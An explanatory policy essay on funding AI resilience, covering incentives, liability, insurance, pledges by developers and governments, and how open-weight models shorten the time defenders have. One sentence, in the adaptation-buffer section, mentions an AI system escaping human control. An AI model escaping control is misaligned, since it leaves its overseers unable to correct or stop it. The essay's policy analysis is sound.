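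Society would gain $20 million a year after costs, but nobody has a reason to buy the service on their own. Even the developer, which would save the most, would spend $10 million to save $3 million. In general, a defence that prevents damage *B* at cost *C* is worth having whenever *B* > *C*, but a single payer who receives a share *s* of the benefit will buy it only if *s* × *B* > *C*.

The hospitals could share the bill. If all 50 joined, each would pay $200,000 and save $240,000. But a hospital that stays out still gets most of the protection, because the service makes attacks on the whole region less rewarding. If nine stay out, the other 41 must pay about $244,000 each, which is more than they save, and the plan fails.

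The same problem affects research. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, write that some scientific datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. Capacity is a separate problem from incentive, since a small water utility might be unable to afford a defence that would save it more than it costs. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time to strengthen their computer security.

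### Rewards for building defences

Bengio and colleagues list several "positive" incentives, which make a defence cheaper or more profitable to provide. All have been used in other fields, with varying success.

In an advance market commitment, funders promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. This removes the risk that a company spends years on a defence and then finds no customers. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that three vaccines followed, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Two of the vaccines were already close to approval when the funders signed, so the money probably did more to expand production than to prompt new research. The method suits products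 that funders can specify years ahead, such as a quick test for any influenza virus, but it is poorly suited to deepfake detectors, because the fakes will have changed by the time a detector is ready.

A tax credit lowers the cost directly. In the example, a 75% credit would cut the developer's bill from $10 million to $2.5 million, less than the $3 million it would save. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) estimated that British companies would have done about 10% less research between 2006 and 2011 without tax relief for it. But a tax credit does not help a public hospital or a city waterworks that pays no tax on profits, and these organisations have the least money for defences.

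Governments can also raise security standards through their own purchases. A supplier that wants a public contract has to meet the buyer's security standard, and may then find it easier to sell the same product to everyone. Simcoe and Toffel (2014) found this effect in California, where cities' rules for green public buildings led private builders to adopt the same standard more often. The new American policy on DNA screening works similarly, through research grants. Neither method reaches suppliers that don't need public money.

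Prizes pay only for success, so competitors bear the risk of failure. The 26 teams that competed for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, won in 2004, together spent more than $100 million. An organiser can also require winners to share their work, as DARPA did when it had AI Cyber Challenge finalists publish their systems. But a prize doesn't pay anyone to maintain the result, and defences against AI need constant updating.

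Bengio and colleagues also mention discounted AI models and lighter regulation. OpenAI now offers verified American government bodies half-price access to one of its cyber-defence products. Britain is considering a regulatory "sandbox" for supervised trials of AI agents that defend critical infrastructure.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability increases the developer's benefit from reducing damage. If courts made the developer in the example pay for 40% of the damage instead of 10%, the warning service would save it $12 million a year, so it would gain even if it paid the full $10 million itself. It might instead find a cheaper way to reduce the damage, such as better safeguards on its model, which would also be a good result.

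The oil industry is a somewhat encouraging precedent for liability. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a 1990 American law made shipowners liable for more of the cost of spills and required them to prove that they could pay. Tankers have since spilled far less oil in American waters, though liability alone does not explain the decline because the law also required double hulls.

Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a disaster has probability *p*, causes damage *L* and the company's assets are *A*, the company's expected bill is at most

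*p* × the smaller of *L* and *A*

Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but a developer worth $100 billion can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected cost is at most $100 million a year. It would therefore lose money by spending $300 million a year to remove the risk, although society would gain a net $700 million a year.

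Too much liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led most American manufacturers to stop making it. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund, now financed by a small tax on each dose. Families of injured children can claim from the fund without proving the manufacturer was at fault.

### What insurers cover in 2026

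Insurance turns a possible future penalty into an annual premium, which an insurer can lower for careful customers. Insurers can also pay for safety work that benefits everyone. In the 1890s, for example, they backed the new Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, lists it among the institutions that made electricity safe. Bengio and colleagues hope insurance will have a similar effect on AI, and their table lists it as a way to encourage long-term investment in safety.

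In 2026, however, many insurers were trying to avoid AI risks. The law firm Fenwick dates the first standard exclusion for generative AI in American general liability policies to January. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising-related claims, and the other two each remove part of that cover. All three are optional, and in July nobody knew how many insurers would use them. The insurer Berkley had gone further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, and even to a customer's failure to notice that someone else's content was AI-generated.

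Some existing policies may still pay. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, gives examples that help to show where cover remains:

| Type of policy | AI losses it may cover | Exclusions on offer |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Some privacy claims, such as those over biometric data | Three standard forms for generative AI |
| Directors and officers | Claims that a company exaggerated its AI's abilities | Berkley's absolute exclusion |
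| Errors and omissions | Privacy and data claims against technology firms | Berkley's absolute exclusion |
| Cyber | Privacy claims, investigations, interrupted business | Varies by insurer |
| Property | Interrupted business | Varies by insurer |

Much of this cover is "silent", meaning that the policy doesn't mention AI, so a claim may lead to a dispute over what the policy covers. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers were still silent in September and that the market had no clear standard. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most customers had not checked theirs.

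Insurance policies that don't mention AI, or that exclude it, do little to encourage safety. An insurer that hasn't considered AI won't charge a careless user more. An exclusion leaves the customer with the whole loss, which should make the customer more careful, but only if it knows about the exclusion and has enough money to lose. A small firm may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

This may be temporary. Fenwick compares AI with cyber risk, which older policies also covered without mentioning it until insurers excluded it and began to sell separate cyber policies. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that some insurers may likewise charge extra for AI risks. Lawsuits are giving insurers more information. AI-related cases rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. Most cases so far have concerned matters such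 as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so they will help insurers price ordinary disputes but provide little information about disasters.

### Pricing a shared failure

Insurers can cope with frequent losses, and even large ones, if their customers don't all claim at once. AI makes this harder because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells policies to 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs the insurer $1 million.

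| | Failures are independent | All 1,000 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Reserve needed | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of the reserve, at 8% a year | $1.6 million | $80 million |
| Price per business | $11,600 | $90,000 |

If failures are independent, claims exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If they all come from one faulty model update that hits everybody, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Its average loss is the same, but investors want a return on the money it must keep ready, so the price is almost eight times as high. Few businesses would pay $90,000 to cover an average loss of $10,000. Real cases lie between the two columns, and the insurer doesn't know where.

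The insurer doesn't know the 1% either, because disasters are rare and claims involving last year's AI model may be a poor guide to this year's.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company had also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, and its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

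Governments have stepped in when insurers withdrew from other risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism. Under a law passed the next year, they must offer businesses cover for it, and the federal government shares the largest losses. A similar scheme for AI could keep insurance available, but if it were too cheap, insurers would have less reason to demand precautions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to develop an American market for AI insurance and argues that good cover would speed up the use of AI.

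### The sums in the report

Bengio and colleagues compare the money committed to resilience with the money invested in AI. Apart from one very large pledge, they name four commitments:

| Funder | Commitment | Purpose | Share of $33.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects, economic opportunity | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects | 0.03% |
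| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million (about $5 million) | Grants to protect societal systems | 0.01% |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Work on watermarking, public education and similar projects | 0.01% |
| **Total** | **About $67 million** | | **0.2%** |

Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Its comparison with the commitments to AI resilience is rough, because the commitments date from different years and some will take several years to spend. The comparison also leaves out defences that nobody labels as AI resilience, such as the American medical stockpile, which received $980 million for 2024.

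In another way, 0.2% is too high. OpenAI's $50 million makes up three quarters of the total, and little of it seems to have gone to defences like those in the report's table. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations, followed by $9.5 million for organisations using AI in their work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) mentions AI literacy, but also job training for young people and mental health support for veterans. Without OpenAI's $50 million, the share falls to 0.05%. A second $50 million, awarded in October 2026, went to 163 nonprofits working in community services, the arts and local journalism.

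### The $25 billion pledge

OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, has pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, about 370 times the four other commitments combined. Bengio and colleagues mention the pledge twice, yet their summary of §3.5 describes industry-linked commitments "in the tens of millions of dollars". That figure is closer to what funders had handed out at the time. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (December 2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would distribute the money.

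The OpenAI Foundation has since given a partial timetable. It expects to invest at least $1 billion within a year across health, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. By mid-2026, according to Zaremba, it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That is about 0.5% of the pledge, but almost twice the total in the table above. Health funding came sooner, with $100 million announced in April and more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September.

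Zaremba's definition of resilience is broader than the report's. The programme covers biological defences, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Work on model safety would count as a technical safeguard in the report, so the amount for defences outside the model is probably less than $130 million.

### New programmes in 2026

The largest new offer is OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on 3 September. It commits $1 billion to subsidised cyber-defence models, training and technical support for essential services, including water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and community banks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* explains that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months.

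$1 billion in credits is worth less than $1 billion in cash. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their stated value, and unused ones cost almost nothing. A utility can use credits to find flaws, and the training may help its staff fix those flaws, but as with PHP, finding a flaw is often easier than getting everyone to install the fix. The utility also can't use credits to hire an engineer or replace an old control system.

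In October, the British government announced £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £70 million for a centre to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). These add up to £295 million, more than 70 times the £4 million in grants that Bengio and colleagues cite. The AI Security Institute gets another £120 million, mainly to test AI systems and develop standards. The plan also includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, which fits the report's suggestion to monitor occupations at risk.

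The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million, again in credits, model access and support. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the announcement gave no start date for the laboratory and didn't say how long the government would take to spend its £100 million. Over ten years, for example, the government's money would come to £10 million a year.

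The new pledges made in 2026 are far larger than the four commitments in the table above, which total about $67 million, but much smaller than the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge. Little of the new money has had time to produce results. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much would be enough, partly because there is little evidence on either the risks or the defences.

### When developers pay for the defences

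Developer-funded resilience may shift responsibility onto the public. A company can release a model that makes attacks easier, then offer potential victims help to defend themselves. If an attack succeeds, the company can blame the victim for not using that help. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that OpenAI announced the $1 billion on the same day that it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cyber capability. The recipients may also come to depend on OpenAI's products and have to pay for them once their credits run out.

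One reply, from Zaremba's essay, is that no general-purpose technology has ever made itself safe, and that societies needed fire brigades as well as fire-resistant materials. The early OpenAI team thought that a good outcome depended mainly on making AI systems behave as intended, but Zaremba now considers that only part of the problem. A practical argument for accepting the help is that a water utility would need defences even if OpenAI had released nothing, because attackers can use any company's model, including models with no working safeguards.

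The reply is a good reason to build defences, but not to let developers decide how much to give and to whom. Electricity became safer partly because building codes placed legal duties on those who installed it. Gifts from developers should supplement safeguards and liability rather than replace either.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how much of the cost governments should pay. One possible compromise is a compulsory levy on developers, like the tax on vaccine doses, with a public body deciding how to spend it. The money could go to engineers' salaries, offline backups or masks, which AI companies cannot provide by offering model credits.

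## What open-weight models change

A levy or a lawsuit can make a developer pay for defences, but neither can recall a model once its weights are published. Anyone with a copy can keep using it, even if the developer regrets the release or goes out of business. Hospitals, banks and DNA suppliers then have to cope with whatever people do with the model.

### Open-weight models in the 2026 edition

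Bengio and colleagues explain in §3.4 of the 2026 edition why publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can get a copy from someone who downloaded it earlier. Companies that have built products on the model also inherit its flaws.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open-weight model. Developers are looking for protections that survive tampering, and the most promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, add that filtering seems to work better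 against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. They judged overall that protections for open-weight models "remain immature".

The developer can't see how people use the model either. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect its misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or verify what it is for. This also weakens incident reporting. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records of what its agents had done. If someone else's agent had breached the portal using an open-weight model on a private computer, the model's developer would have had no records to search.

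Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. A chart in the same section shows a gap of about one year, based on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines 39 tests.

The International AI Safety Report also describes substantial benefits of open-weight models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities and small companies can study or adapt one only if someone else publishes the weights. Users can adapt an open-weight model to a minority language, or run it on their own computers and keep sensitive data there. For a model that isn't capable enough to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk.

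### The link to resilience

§3.5 mentions open-weight models only in a cross-reference. It calls resilience a complement to model-level safeguards, but doesn't rank the two or discuss whether more of one could make up for less of the other.

The link between the sections is therefore an inference, though a fairly direct one. If users can remove a model's trained safeguards, and the developer can neither filter nor monitor its use, only the last of the report's four layers of protection is still fully in place, so society depends more on resilience. That doesn't mean resilience can replace the missing layers, and a simple calculation suggests how hard that would be.

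### Three layers fewer

In the earlier example of attacks on hospitals, the four layers together let through 30 of 1,000 attempts. If the attackers switch to an open-weight model, the filters and monitoring disappear. The model's training lets through 90% of attempts instead of 30%, because most attackers can remove its safeguards or find a copy without them.

| Share of attempts that each layer lets through | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-weight model, much stronger hospitals |
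|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Filters | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Hospitals' own defences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.033 |
| **Successful attacks per 1,000 attempts** | **30** | **450** | **30** |

Successful attacks rise fifteenfold, from 30 to 450. The hospitals now stop half of the 900 attempts that reach them, and they would have to stop about 97% to get back to 30. None of the evidence on passwords, patches or network segments suggests that ordinary hospitals could do this soon.

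Hospitals could instead limit the damage from each attack. If split networks and backups hold each disruption to five days, 30 attacks cause 150 days of disruption and 450 attacks cause 2,250. To get back to 150 days, hospitals would have to restore service within eight hours every time. Combining the two approaches is less daunting. Hospitals that stopped 80% of attempts and recovered from the rest within 20 hours would also lose 150 days.

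The example assumes that every attacker switches to the open-weight model. If a share *w* of them do, the number of successful attacks is

1,000 × (0.45 × *w* + 0.03 × (1 − *w*))

With *w* at 10%, there would be 72 successful attacks in total, 45 of them by switchers. Even a small number of switchers would therefore more than double the number of successful attacks.

Other omissions make the calculation too pessimistic. An open-weight model is usually weaker than the best closed one, so some attempts would fail because the model isn't capable enough. The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can choose to filter requests and close accounts. Hospitals can use the same model to look for their own weaknesses. And if the developer filtered the training data well, removing the safeguards may not help an attacker much.

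However, the number of attempts could also rise, because people who run a model privately don't risk a ban or a report to the police. The calculation also counts all successful attacks equally. A single engineered epidemic could do more harm than 450 disrupted hospitals, and restoring backups would not reverse it.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model is the risk that the release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A dangerous model may add little risk if attackers already have something just as good. For example, a model that only repeats what people can find with a search engine adds little, even if its answers look alarming.

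Bengio and colleagues present this as one way to judge open releases, but warn that small increases can add up. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the risk of a serious attack by 5%. The combined effect is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

or an increase of 63%. If the risk was 10% a year before the first release, it is about 16% after the tenth. A regulator who compared each model only with those already available could approve all ten and never see an increase of more than 5%.

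A regulator could avoid this by measuring every release against a fixed starting point. A 20% limit on the total increase would allow three such releases, since a fourth would take the total to almost 22%. But the fourth developer could fairly complain that its model was no more dangerous than the other three.

The 63% may also be too high. If the ten models have much the same abilities, the first may add 5% and the others almost nothing, because anyone who wanted those abilities already has them. Risk compounds only when each release gives attackers something new, such as a skill, a lower price or a version that runs on cheaper computers. One careless release therefore lowers the marginal risk of every similar model that follows, which gives developers an awkward incentive.

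Marginal risk depends on defences too. A model that helps someone design a dangerous DNA sequence adds less risk in a country where every supplier screens its orders than in one where some don't. In the example, defences would keep the total risk steady if they cut it by just under 5% between releases. Better resilience therefore makes open release safer, so people who favour openness have their own reason to fund resilience work.

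### The adaptation buffer

Defences take time to build, so it matters how much warning society gets. Leading models show what attackers will soon be able to do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period before such abilities become widely available an "adaptation buffer". She proposes using it for projects such as preparing infrastructure operators for new kinds of attack, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

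A government that wants to track the most advanced AI can concentrate on the few developers with the largest computing clusters. Keeping a particular ability from everyone, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, is harder because the cost of reproducing that ability keeps falling. Toner writes that an ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster often needs only a gaming chip a couple of years later. Similarly, if nuclear weapons had needed less uranium each year, inspectors would eventually have had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

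Pilz, Heim and Brown analysed the same process in 2023. As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, more people can afford a model of a given standard, while the richest developers use the same improvements to build better ones. New abilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at a few large companies. This makes a buffer possible, provided those companies look for the dangers and tell other people about them.

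Toner starts the clock when experts can clearly forecast an ability, which may be before any model has it. The length of the buffer is then

warning before the first model + lag until wide availability

If testers see an ability coming two months ahead and open-weight models match it six months after it appears, defenders have eight months to prepare. Better forecasting lengthens the first period, and limited restrictions on release lengthen the second. Toner supports both, but opposes trying to prevent access indefinitely, because that would need ever more intrusive controls and still fail.

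Several things could shorten this buffer. Someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer for that ability. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft by December 2025, but considered the industry's security uneven and possibly too weak against sophisticated attackers. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks if AI advances very fast. The argument also covers only misuse by people, because there is much less experience to suggest that societies could adapt to an AI system that escapes human control.

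### How far behind open-weight models are now

The gap has narrowed since the 2026 edition came out. Measurements from the second half of 2026 range from three to seven months:

| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, quoted by Mozilla | General ability, on average | About 4 months |
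| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

The first two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counted how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for openness, fitted trends to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. It found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Projecting the trends that far ahead is uncertain, especially since a developer can keep its best model private for as long as it likes.

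Of the estimated lags, the one for cyber abilities is the longest and the most relevant to resilience against cyberattacks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry reports that the best open-weight model on its cyber index is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A lag of six to seven months is still a large difference in ability. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), reported that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, a closed model six to seven months ahead can complete tasks 2.3 to 2.6 times as long. The newest models had improved faster than the trend, so the true ratio may be higher.

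All of these figures depend on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring models from every period with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. The gap almost disappears on an old test that nearly every model now passes, but a new and difficult test may show a gap that matters more to a hospital.

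GLM-5.3 probably fell short of the cyber results of spring 2026. It was in use by August, so a lag of six to seven months puts it at about the level of the best closed models of the previous winter, before Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April. No published test seems to show an open-weight model solving The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview solved. But if the lag has stayed the same, an open-weight model should have become able to solve it in October or November, and one may exist that nobody has tested. The same lag would put an open-weight match for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, in March or April 2027.

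Defenders may not get all of this time. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so an ability may exist for months before outsiders learn of it. Early access schemes such as Project Glasswing let selected defenders use a model for part of this period.

### What defenders can do in six months

Some defensive work fits easily into a buffer of six or seven months, and some doesn't come close.

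| Task | Time | Fits into six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a typical patch for an exploited flaw on half of the affected machines | About 55 days | Yes |
| Producing the PHP patches, once the flaw was a priority | 71 days | Yes |
| Developing and authorising Moderna's coronavirus vaccine | 342 days | No |
| American DNA screening policy, from the president's order to full force | About 29 months | No |
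| Replacing industrial control equipment | Years, as some of it runs for decades | No |

The time before attackers get a capable open-weight model may be long enough for each defensive task alone but too short for all of them in sequence. Suppose that a leading model reveals a serious flaw, the developers need 71 days to write a patch, and the number of unpatched machines then halves every 55 days. If attackers get an open-weight model that can exploit the flaw after six and a half months, about 20% of machines are still exposed. If they get it after 93 days, 76% are. Halving the time nearly quadruples the number of targets because writing the patch takes up 71 of the 93 days. Both percentages exclude systems that will never get a patch. One estimate put these at about half of the systems vulnerable to the PHP flaws.

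Buying something new takes longer than installing an update. Many public bodies set their budgets once a year, so a water utility that learns of a danger just after its budget is fixed may have to wait almost a year to order anything, while the buffer lasts only a few months. It then has to choose a supplier, install the equipment and train its staff. The buffer is therefore most useful to organisations that already have automatic updates, tested backups and people on duty. Others need to start preparing before the danger appears in any particular model.

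Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, but the US policy on DNA screening won't take full effect until more than two years later.

### The case for putting resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to "become central". They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they look for protections that work whichever model an attacker uses. They take AI's potential seriously, but argue that how quickly it affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on new capabilities.

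Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. Controls on nuclear weapons were expensive but could work, because nobody can make such a weapon without enriched uranium. AI has no comparable material, and its basic techniques are well known. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. If these restrictions delayed the spread by only a few months, the urgent task would still be to strengthen defences. Relying on restrictions alone is also risky, because a cheaper way of training models could make them ineffective at any time, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

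They also point to precedents. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and improved their browsers and operating systems. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. The American government did try to restrict encryption, partly through export controls, but it later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

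The most serious objection is that governments have been slow to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this, writing that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that resilience needs many institutions to cooperate, which the American federal government does badly. A plan that depends on thousands of organisations improving at once may be no more realistic than one that depends on a few developers holding back.

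A developer who delays a release and finds no danger can still publish the weights, having lost some months of revenue and research, but one who publishes first can't withdraw them if a danger is discovered later. This is a good argument for waiting when a model has an ability that nobody has yet studied properly, though it doesn't justify an indefinite ban. The precedents from computing are also less reassuring for biology, where nobody can send out a patch.

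### The case for limits on release

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has a different emphasis in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published eight days after Kapoor and colleagues' paper. The committee warns that the most capable models are advancing faster than society's ability to manage their risks. It lists ten gaps in British law and policy, including weak safeguards for irreversible releases, no requirement for evidence of safety before release, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute tests models only when developers voluntarily give it access, and they don't have to act on what it finds.

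Limits are easier to put in place than resilience because only a few companies can train a leading model, and checking a handful of releases a year is a far smaller job than securing every hospital and waterworks. A check before release can also prevent irreparable harm. The Committee adds that using AI to find a flaw in a computer system protects essential services only if someone can identify the affected systems and deploy a fix. Where that will take years, it makes sense to slow down the attackers' tools as well.

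A delay is difficult to enforce because no country controls enough of the developers. Most leading models, open and closed, come from firms in the United States and China, which the Committee acknowledges are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Any delay works only until a capable developer that doesn't take part publishes its weights. If American and British law required a 12-month wait before publishing weights, and a Chinese company published a comparable model after six months, the buffer would last six months. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

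International agreement could change this, and the Committee is collecting evidence on a global convention that Britain might pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Until then, national limits would still make a restricted model harder for casual users to find, because large hosting sites and businesses usually obey the law. Skilled attackers, who are the most able to do serious damage with the model, would probably get it anyway.

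### The case for openness

Some people go further and argue that publishing weights itself contributes to resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan provide part of the evidence, noting that for years anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Criminals could use them too, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing and paid for much of the tools' development. The tools became a normal part of computer security.

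Open-weight models could help in the same way. A hospital could use one to examine its own software without sending confidential files to an AI company. It wouldn't need a developer's approval to ask about attacks, and it could keep using the model after a free trial ended or during an outage at OpenAI. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. Mozilla reports that in September the best one scored only three points below the leading closed model at 60% of the cost. Outside researchers can also study these models closely, which makes it more likely that someone will find their flaws, though Bengio and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed.

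Older flaw-finding tools needed an expert to turn a flaw into a usable attack, but GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack on a simulated network from beginning to end. When an open-weight model can do the same, it will help attackers who lack that expertise, while defenders will still have to get their patches installed. In the earlier model of software flaws, better tools for both sides make the average machine less safe if only half of users install the fixes. Defenders with access to a stronger closed model also gain little from an open one that is six months older, so the defenders who benefit most are organisations left out of developers' access schemes. Many organisations are in this position, including most small hospitals outside rich countries, but few have staff who could run a large model themselves.

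The argument is weakest for harms in which the victim can't use the model to defend themselves. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Detection software can help find such images, but publishing the generators did not help the children depicted.

### Where the disagreement remains

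The three positions are closer than their slogans make them sound. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee writes that no single approach is sufficient. Toner has found that many people who call for "nonproliferation" want only to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to Toner's own view.

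There is still disagreement about how long a delay governments can achieve without intrusive controls, and whether anybody would use it well. The answer probably differs between kinds of harm. In computer security, a few extra months can be valuable because organisations can install many patches in that time. In biology, the same delay achieves little unless DNA screening, stockpiles and vaccine factories are already on the way, so the case for leaving dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models altogether is stronger.

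A regulator could also combine the two approaches by making release depend on the state of the defences. For example, a developer whose model had found serious flaws in common software might keep the weights private until 90% of affected machines had the fixes. At the usual rate, with the number of unpatched machines halving every 55 days, that would take about six months from the release of the patches. Open-weight models already lag by about that long in cyber ability, so the rule might not delay such developers much. A similar condition for biology, such as screening by every DNA supplier, would have no end date until more countries require screening by law.
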